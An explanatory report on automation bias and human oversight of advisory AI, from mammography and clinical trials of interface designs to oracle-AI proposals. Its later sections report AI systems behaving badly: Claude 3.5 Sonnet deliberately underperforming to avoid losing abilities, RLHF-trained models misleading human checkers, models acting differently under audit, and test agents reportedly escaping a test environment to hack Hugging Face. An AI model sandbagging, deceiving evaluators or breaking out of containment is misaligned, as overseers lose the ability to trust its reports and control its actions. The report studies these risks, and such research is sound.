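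After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used AI and 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were about the same (3.7% and 3.8%). The unadjusted detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the AI group with fewer women who had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this, though they tested the correction in several ways. MASAI is stronger evidence because its groups were assigned at random.

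PRAIM does show how people responded to each kind of advice. Radiologists saw the safety-net alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times. Doctors then diagnosed 204 cancers among those women. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, whereas older CAD produced hundreds of marks for every cancer. The second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 anyway. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the alerts that radiologists rejected.

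The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Among examinations that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, where no reader used the AI viewer. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The difference of 16 could be due to chance or to differences between the groups, since this comparison is unadjusted. Radiologists could also have overlooked cancers because the tag led them to expect none. Even then, the number missed would be much smaller than the 204 cancers linked to the alerts.

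Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In MASAI, radiologists found only six cancers in 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000. These figures are an argument for leaving low-risk scans to the software, but the system would then no longer be advisory for those women, because its decision would be final. Gommers told ecancer that the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists and that at least one still has to read each scan.

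### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between old and new comes from accuracy. The 2003 software marked most healthy cases and missed about half of the cancers in its test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 British mammograms. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the radiologist 43.7%, with specificities of 94.3% and 95.2%. (Both sensitivities look low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the scan.)

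Both kinds of software could mislead readers equally easily, and readers could still do worse with one and better with the other than they do alone. Suppose a radiologist finds 71% of cancers working alone but, with software, finds 90% of the cancers it marks and only 39% of those it misses. The 71% and 39% come from Taib and colleagues' experiment, and the 90% is an assumption.

| Share of cancers the software marks | Share the radiologist finds with it | Change from working alone |
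|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.5% | 6.5 points worse |
| 63% | 71% | None |
| 90% | 85% | 14 points better |

In all three rows, when the software misses a cancer, the radiologist's chance of finding it falls by 32 points. Better software only makes these misses rarer. The actual break-even point will be different because real cancers that software misses are usually harder to see, but the same principle applies.

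Workflow explains some of the rest. Older CAD marked almost every scan and left the radiologist to sort the marks. PRAIM interrupted fewer than 1% of readings, and only when the radiologist and the AI disagreed about a very suspicious scan. MASAI moved the second reader to the 7% of scans where cancer was most common. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm hid the AI's result from radiologists and treated the AI as a separate reader whose suspicions could send a scan to a group discussion. That study also found more cancers, which suggests that part of AI's benefit comes from adding another opinion rather than from influencing how radiologists read scans.

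The studies also address different questions. To study what happens when the AI misses a cancer, Taib and colleagues chose a test in which it missed 14 of 40 cancers. MASAI measured what happens when the AI makes mistakes at its ordinary rate. The registry studies examined what happened when clinics bought a product and used it however they liked. That is often the question a hospital manager needs to answer, and the hardest to answer cleanly.

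### Judging advisory systems elsewhere

Advice that misleads people can still do more good than harm, as with CORA in the dermatology experiment. But MASAI's good results do not show that its radiologists would notice if the software got worse.

Radiologists might well not notice a change in an AI system's performance. When the British researchers ran Google's system live at 12 sites, its scores had shifted enough that they needed to reset its thresholds. Paola Clauser, a radiologist quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may overlook a change after an update to the software or the X-ray machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases. Testing the radiologists as well would mean showing them known cancers with falsely low scores, in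 a training set or another setting that can't harm a patient.

This matters more as the software's role grows. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. A fault that lowered the scores would remove second readers from the scans that needed them, whereas a fault in older CAD could only remove marks. Sweden reached this arrangement through a public trial, so it isn't automation creep, but the trial tested one AI system with mostly experienced radiologists in one region. It also can't show whether years of reading with AI would weaken those radiologists' skills, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested might happen.

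MASAI's design would suit other advisory systems used in many decisions whose outcomes can be checked later. A hospital group could randomly assign wards to a sepsis alarm and count deaths as well as alerts. A benefits agency could do the same with software that recommends whether to pay claims, if it audited approvals and refusals in both groups. Nobody can run such a trial on missile warnings. Simulations can measure how often officers believe a false alarm, as Taib and colleagues' test did for missed cancers, but the mammography results show that this rate alone doesn't establish whether the system makes people safer.

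## Trials of designs meant to keep human judgment independent

An organisation that cannot improve its software can still change when people see the advice, what they see with it, and who checks their decisions. The aim is to help people reject wrong advice without rejecting right advice. Researchers have mostly tested changes to the screen in single sessions of about an hour or less. Most evidence on working procedures comes from ordinary practice, often without a comparison group.

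### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, they had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

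| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three versions worked about equally well. They restored just under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Each participant spent about 15 minutes on the study, so it can't show whether the effect would last.

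In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4, and varied whether the physician or the AI answered first. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when the AI went first. The gap between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how answering first would work with a less accurate system.

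Having physicians answer first also made the AI less independent, because they gave it their own answers along with the case. In a sample of those cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. A physician could easily mistake this overlap for confirmation. The AI could give a real second opinion only if it analysed the case before receiving the physician's answer.

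In Pesapane and colleagues' mammography experiment, radiologists who read the image before seeing the advice followed wrong advice almost as often as those who did not. Having their own answer seems to help people resist wrong advice only if they have a reason to defend that answer.

### Hiding CAD marks until the reader asks

Ordinary CAD marks draw a radiologist's eye to certain spots and away from others. An alternative design shows the software's assessment of a spot only after the radiologist clicks on it. In 2013 Rianne Hupse and colleagues tested this with nine readers. The readers judged malignant masses more accurately with this design than without software, while ordinary marks did not clearly help.

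AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a later experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, in which students searched mammogram-like images for a perfectly formed letter T. When the software marked its findings from the start, students were much more likely to miss a target that the software had also missed, especially when only 10% of images contained one. When 31 other students saw the software's finding only after selecting a spot, its misses no longer affected their performance. The benefit was small, and it disappeared when half the images contained a target.

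The result with rare targets is encouraging because targets are also rare in screening, but students looking for letters are very different from radiologists looking for cancer. With this design, CAD also no longer serves its original purpose, because the software cannot point out a cancer where the radiologist never clicks. Neither experiment tested whether the benefit lasts.

### Withholding doubtful advice

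Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians treating patients described in written cases of acute respiratory failure. An AI system scored three possible causes for each patient. When a prediction was likely to do harm, one group saw the AI's score and the other saw a message that the model "defers to you".

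| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the advice prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed in advance that it did not mean this. For these patients, missing a needed treatment may be more harmful than giving an unneeded one. The experiment also favored the design, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which advice to withhold, while a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

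People may be less likely to under-use an AI's advice if the AI sometimes stays silent. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always appropriate. They accepted less of it as the session went on, apparently because evaluating it was tiring. Participants whose AI gave no advice on some decisions stayed more engaged.

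### Confidence signals and warnings

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

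This is one of the better results for any screen design, but the light gave physicians additional evidence about the case as well as encouraging them to think, because it was based on the average rating of three other language models. Those models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves, and a green light on a shared mistake could make physicians more confident in it. The trial tested both cues together, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

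The wording of AI advice can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or police to a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI system led them to choose police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. Weaker wording presumably reduces the influence of good advice too.

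*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings with 150 participants, who chatted with an AI that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a worse and more expensive hotel. They followed 71.7% of its steering without a warning and 53.7% when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, a form of cognitive forcing, they followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other results. The paper suggests that writing the reply may have used up attention participants needed for reading the chat. A warning that people can dismiss with a click could lose its effect after a few hundred appearances, as many medication alerts have, and a single session would not reveal this.

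### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested explanations of an AI's answers on three tasks, with about 100 people in each condition. In two tasks, people judged whether a review of a beer or a book was positive. The third used logic questions from a law school entrance exam. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and 88% when an explanation was added. Explanations written by a human expert did not clearly help either. On the beer and law questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

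People and AI together were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, even without explanations. This gives some support to showing the AI's confidence, but every AI condition showed it, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the advice.

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations helped people reject wrong advice when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. The AI suggested an exit, and the explanation showed the route to it. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall. On the largest mazes, people who saw the route followed wrong advice less often. On smaller mazes, the route made no clear difference, and directions in words ("left, up, right") did not help on mazes of any size. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted wrong exits at an average rate of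 zero.

Medical software can seldom identify its own mistakes. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses worse, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. The FDA's transparency advice probably works best for software whose recommendations a doctor can compare with a guideline.

Better explanations may also help mainly by persuading people to accept good advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI, and *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* says the format led them to rely on the model more appropriately. But these radiologists matched GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation, so the improvement came mostly from cases where GPT-4 was right.

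Some designers deliberately leave explanations incomplete. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance in experiments on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. According to *AI Watchdog*, full explanations reduced it more than partial ones.

### Second readers, human and AI

In blind double review, two reviewers judge the same case without seeing each other's answer, and a third person or a discussion settles disagreements. If each reviewer catches 70% of errors, together they catch 91% when their misses are independent, but still only 70% when they always miss the same errors.

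In 2008, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled studies of breast screening. Compared with a single reader, two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements had 8% higher odds of finding a cancer and 6% lower odds of recalling a woman. Not every second reader was blind to the first reader's verdict. A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) found that blind double reading caught a larger share of cancers than non-blind double reading.

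A second person who sees the same advice may add much less than a blind reviewer. In Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation, two-person crews made about as many automation errors as people working alone. The main drawback of blind review is the extra labour, since it nearly doubles the number of readings.

An AI reviewer would be cheaper, but it can also defer to a machine. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes falsely described a missing safety check as present, and others described an existing check as missing. The study covered 916 pairs and 11 model configurations.

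False assurances cut the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Missing marks likewise misled radiologists who read with AI more than wrong marks did.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate request, then show it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model the gain was about half as large and could be due to chance. An organisation that uses AI to review AI should test the reviewer with false assurances as well as false alarms.

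### Accountability and planted errors

People check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues told some students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation errors than students who were held accountable for something else or not held accountable at all. Higher pay for correct answers had a similar effect in the maze experiments.

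Real employers often don't know which decisions were correct, so fear of blame may encourage workers to agree with the AI rather than to be accurate. Planted errors solve this problem because the employer knows the right answer in advance.

For years, airports have used software that inserts the image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to report it, and the computer then reveals that it was a test so that nobody searches the passenger. These planted threats measure performance and also make threats appear more often. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, could reduce misses when targets became rare again. It is harder to establish how much planted threats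 improve detection at real checkpoints, because airports rarely know how many real weapons got through.

Suppose a hospital plants 50 wrong recommendations and its reviewers catch 30. The estimated catch rate is 30 / 50, or 60%. An approximate 95% confidence interval is:

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.6 ± 0.136

The true rate is therefore plausibly between 46% and 74%. Halving the width of that range would take about 200 planted errors. The estimate can still help show how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they also caught 12 real errors that month, there were probably about 20, so about eight got through.

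This assumes that reviewers treat planted errors like real ones. Suppose they recognise 15 of the 50 as tests, perhaps because the patient numbers look odd, and reject all 15. That leaves 15 catches among the other 35, so their catch rate for errors they did not recognise is 43%, not 60%. The confidence interval does not account for this bias, because it covers only chance. Planting more errors would narrow the interval without removing the bias. The errors also need to resemble the system's own mistakes.

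Tests take up reviewers' time, and a planted error that somebody fails to remove could harm a patient.

### Limits on workload, rotation and practice

EU rules normally allow baggage screeners to examine X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work or rest. Buser and colleagues (2023) tested a longer limit at an international airport for four months. Twenty-two screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, while a control group kept to 20 minutes. The longer sessions did not reduce detection when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, screeners sped up and missed more as the hour went on.

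That result supports limiting volume as well as time. US law limits people who examine cervical smears to 100 slides a day. Congress set that limit after newspaper reports that overworked technicians were missing cancers, not after a trial. Such limits require more staff. A limit that is generous on a quiet day may also be much too high when cases are difficult.

Fatigue does not affect every kind of review. In 2016, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published a randomised trial of about 1.2 million women in English breast screening. In half of the batches, the second reader went through the scans in a different order from the first, so that they would not both be tired when they reached the same woman's scans. This did not increase the number of cancers found, and detection did not fall towards the end of a batch.

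Regular practice without the system is meant to preserve skill. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found their hand-flying a little rusty but mostly sound. The pilots had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Practice for people who review AI advice should therefore include reaching a judgment as well as operating the equipment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, training in recognising fatigue and work that preserves skills, but they present no trial of any of these for people who supervise AI agents.

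### Two independent kinds of sensor

The US looks for confirmation of a nuclear attack warning from two types of sensor that rely on different physics, an arrangement called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars later detect the missiles in flight. Sunlight reflected off a cloud might trigger a false alarm from a satellite but would not appear on radar.

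In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training program appeared on live US warning displays. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert. A faulty computer chip caused more false warnings in June 1980, and officers did the same check. These incidents are good evidence that checking warnings against the sensors can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

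Suppose each of two sensors mistakenly reports an attack for one harmless event in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so for one event in a million. But if both do so for one event in 10,000, perhaps because the same AI program interprets both feeds, these shared false alarms are 100 times as common. AI that merges sensor data could therefore weaken the safeguard of checking one sensor against another, even while every sensor still works.

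Requiring agreement also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each sensor independently detects 95% of attacks, both will detect the same attack only about 90% of the time. Waiting for radar uses up some of the few minutes a leader has to decide.

### Objections to slowing people down

Most of these designs take time. A 30-second wait before each of 200 recommendations would take up 100 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which reviewers could otherwise use to examine doubtful cases more closely.

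People also dislike the designs that protect them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the more participants liked and trusted their design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Staff who can choose their software may avoid the safer version, and those who can't may learn to enter a meaningless first answer, as doctors have learned to pick a meaningless reason for overriding an alert. *Who Does What?* cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

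The most serious objection is that friction can discourage people from taking good advice. The averages from the meal experiment imply that when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its advice appeared at once and 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. That five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would prevent about 10 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and cause about 48.

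This is a good reason not to put cognitive forcing on every recommendation. The objection is weaker when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, such as wrongly approving a strike or deleting a database. An organisation could limit the requirement to those decisions, and have people record their own answer before seeing the AI's or have a second reader check the case.

The designs below are in order of how well the evidence supports a benefit, with the best supported first.

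| Design | Best evidence | Has the effect lasted? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second reader | Pooled studies of real breast screening | Screening programmes have used it for decades |
| Confidence signals and warnings | Randomised experiments by Qazi and colleagues and in *AI Watchdog* | Not tested |
| Limits on time and volume | Airport study, with a benefit only under high workload | For four months |
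| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues, though later results are mixed | Not tested |
| Explanations | Many experiments, with benefits mainly where checking is easy | Not tested |
| Accountability for accuracy | Experiments with students and online workers | Not tested |
| Withholding doubtful advice | Jabbour and colleagues, with fewer unneeded treatments but no fewer missed ones | Not tested |
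| CAD marks on request | Two small experiments | Not tested |
| Planted errors | Useful for measurement, with laboratory evidence that they improve detection | Unclear, despite years of use at airports |
| Two kinds of sensor | A few false alarms that officers caught | Too few cases to tell |
| Practice without the system | Indirect evidence from pilots | Not tested for AI advice |

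## Whether an advisory limit could contain advanced AI

An AI system that can only give advice cannot open a valve or launch a missile, however capable it is. Some researchers who worry about AI far more capable than people have therefore proposed building an "oracle AI", which can only answer questions. Much of the debate about oracles predates today's chatbots, so it relies more on argument than on evidence.

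### Oracles and tools

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined oracles in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They considered ways to isolate such a system and shape its goals, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle can affect the world through people who act on its answers.

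In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both may do the same calculation to find the action that best serves a goal, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but leaves the driving to him.

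Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he called Karnofsky's proposal a "planning Oracle". Drivers care about only a few features of a route, such as how long it takes, but a plan to cure a disease could have thousands of side effects. If its reader has time for only 20, the reader's decision depends heavily on which 20 the system shows. Yudkowsky argued that choosing well requires a good model of what people care about, so designers of a tool face much the same problem as designers of an agent.

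An advisory system may also recommend abandoning the limit. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a planning system is itself an unusually effective resource for its owner, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner could refuse, but would be rejecting the option the system had correctly identified as most effective.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gives two economic reasons for expecting tools to lose to agents: agents do not have to wait for people, and systems that can choose their own experiments and computations learn more. If an agent finishes a 200-step task in 10 minutes, adding a 30-second human check to every step would make the task take 110 minutes. The second reason is weaker, because today's models get much of their ability from predicting existing text, before they take any action.

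AI companies have built agents anyway. *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes this to business sense and demand from users. Claude Code's users show this demand, since they approve nearly all of its permission prompts and many switch the prompts off. But regulation can change what competition favours. The FDA exemption already rewards companies for making software whose recommendations a clinician can check, and a government could reward advisory systems in other fields.

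### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle may have a reason to manipulate its readers even if its only goal is accuracy. Suppose a regulator asks an oracle whether a shaky bank will fail this month. If the regulator publishes a forecast of failure, depositors will withdraw their money and the bank will probably collapse, which would make the forecast accurate.

| Forecast | Chance of being right if people read it | Chance of being right if nobody reads it |
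|---|---|---|
| The bank will fail | 99% | 5% |
| The bank will survive | 97% | 95% |

An oracle that maximises its accuracy would predict failure, because its own forecast would bring the failure about.

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a solution in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. Somebody asks a question, and the oracle writes an answer that nobody can see yet.
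2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer permanently from readers. Suppose it does so 1% of the time.
3. If the device hides the answer, a program waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy.
4. If the device releases the answer, people read it and use it. The oracle receives a fixed score, whatever it said and whatever happens next.

The oracle's expected score is therefore:

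0.01 × (expected accuracy if nobody reads the answer) + 0.99 × (fixed score)

The second term is the same for every answer, so only the first can affect which answer the oracle gives. When nobody reads the forecast, a prediction of survival is right 95% of the time and a prediction of failure 5%, so the oracle predicts survival. The regulator reads that forecast 99% of the time.

This removes the reward for manipulating readers, but it works only for questions that a program can score later, such as what next month's unemployment rate will be, and not for questions such as whether a bail policy is fair. Each answer also describes a world in which nobody has read it, which may differ from the world in which people act on it. Each question has to be scored separately, because otherwise the system could increase its reward by using one answer to influence later questions. An honest answer can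 still be mistaken, or it can be accurate and dangerous.

The argument also assumes that training produces a system that maximises its score. Developers cannot yet guarantee this for large language models, which may learn other aims.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a broader alternative to agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world rather than pursue goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the data, the answer should reflect their disagreement instead of confidently following one.

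An ordinary language model learns to continue text as a person might, which can include flattery and deception. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its data as something somebody wrote, and infer what might have led them to write it. Good trial results might explain a company's claim that its drug is safe, but so might a wish to sell the drug.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system to supervise agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm, and a guardrail would block the action if that chance exceeded a threshold. The system would then do more than advise, because it could stop an action on its own, as a hard stop does in prescribing software.

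The 2025 paper is a research plan rather than a test of a working system. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. In January 2026 he said the work had made him considerably more optimistic about a technical solution. His optimism deserves some weight, but showing that the design works would require comparing the system's probabilities with what actually happens, which is feasible for frequent events and very hard for catastrophes. A company could also turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step and carrying out each answer.

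### What changes when the adviser is more capable

Most of the evidence on advisory systems comes from software that scores a form or marks an image. Its users often had information it lacked, such as what child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County heard on calls. People checking a much more capable system would have that advantage less often.

Training can make this problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models trained on human approval. People with a few minutes to check the models' answers accepted wrong ones more often after this training, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. The models had become better at convincing people but not at the tasks. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' concern that training on tired users' approvals will make errors harder to notice.

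Some methods can help people check an AI that knows more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AI models argue for opposing answers about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. But the debaters could quote from the story, and a program verified the quotations, whereas many real decisions have no source that settles the matter.

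The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When a model does this, a reviewer who asks for the basis of its recommendation may receive an explanation that leaves out whatever produced it, and may be unable to check the basis. The reviewer can still check some results directly, such as a mathematical proof, which a proof-checking program can verify regardless of how the model found it. No such program exists for a sentencing recommendation or an assessment of an enemy's intentions.

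### Persuasion

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,242 people. Participants took an online quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. Participants also earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it 46% of the time with the AI and 35% with the person. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the figures were 89% and 85%. The AI's advantage over people was larger when it argued for a wrong answer.

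AI may be more persuasive when it knows something about the listener. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people.

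A much larger experiment found that a model's training and instructions mattered more than personal information. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Warnings may not be enough to counter this, since people in the 2026 *AI Watchdog* experiment still followed more than half of the AI's steering when a warning appeared.

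These results do not show that an AI could talk a general into a war, because most participants had little at stake and no colleagues to consult. But the models were not superhuman in other respects, and a more capable adviser would presumably be at least as persuasive. The power to refuse advice is a weaker safeguard if the adviser can influence whether people want to refuse.

### Hidden aims and shared errors

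An AI system with aims of its own might behave better when it is being tested, which a faulty sepsis alarm would not do. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems. It answered 99% correctly when it had a reason to do well, but only 34% after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The scenario was artificial and the model is now old, but the result shows that a system can pursue an aim solely by varying the quality of its answers.

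Ordinary accuracy checks are reliable only if the audited work is typical of the rest. If a system answers differently when an audit seems likely, auditors could find no errors and still be badly wrong about how it behaves elsewhere.

A capable adviser is also likely to serve many institutions at once. Suppose 100 hospitals face the same unusual drug reaction and each uses a different system with a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If the errors are independent, on average one hospital makes the mistake, and the others' results may reveal it. If all 100 use the same system, there is a 99% chance that none makes the mistake and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but when the shared system is wrong, a doctor who phones another hospital for a second opinion gets the same wrong answer.

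Using different models may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each picked at random from three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time.

### Why the limit could still help

People sometimes reject advice from software. Doctors in Alabama dismissed almost 99% of their allergy alerts, and judges in Kentucky drifted back to their old habits despite a law that favoured the risk score. This is evidence against the assumption that people inevitably end up obeying whatever software recommends. But these doctors and judges often refused for poor reasons, so their behaviour doesn't show that they would catch a well-hidden mistake.

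Institutions can also keep expensive safeguards for a long time. European screening programmes have paid for a second radiologist for decades, and the US has long sought confirmation of a missile attack from two kinds of sensor. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) reviewed fifty older ways of controlling dangerous activities and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. That is encouraging for a company or government thinking of going first, although the review may miss rules that collapsed too quickly to be studied. The US bar on removing people from nuclear-use decisions lasted about 19 months. Aviation authorities deliberately made TCAS advice obligatory because the evidence favoured the change.

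Removing a system's ability to act directly also prevents some harms completely. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). A system that could not run commands or reach a network could not have done that. But the agents were supposed to stay inside a test environment, and McKee writes that they broke out of it. A written rule that a system may only advise therefore protects little unless engineers also remove its ability to act, as CISA's one-way network designs are meant to do.

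Even a person who is easy to persuade slows an AI down. An AI agent can repeat a harmful action thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas an AI adviser has to wait for somebody to act on each recommendation. In the Chinese ship case, the delay between the false report and the boarding gave officials a chance to find the mistake. How much such a delay helps depends on whether anyone uses it to check.

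### Gradual disempowerment

Even if an advisory limit held in every office, people could still lose control of society as a whole. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI does these things more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. For example, a government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' jobs, so it would have less need to keep them content.

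People could lose influence to AI without a conflict, and without any AI system seeking power, as each firm or ministry delegates a little more because its competitors do. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that gain economic power can use it to influence the laws that might have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be irreversible. McKee describes a similar process inside organisations, where people give control away "one delegation at a time".

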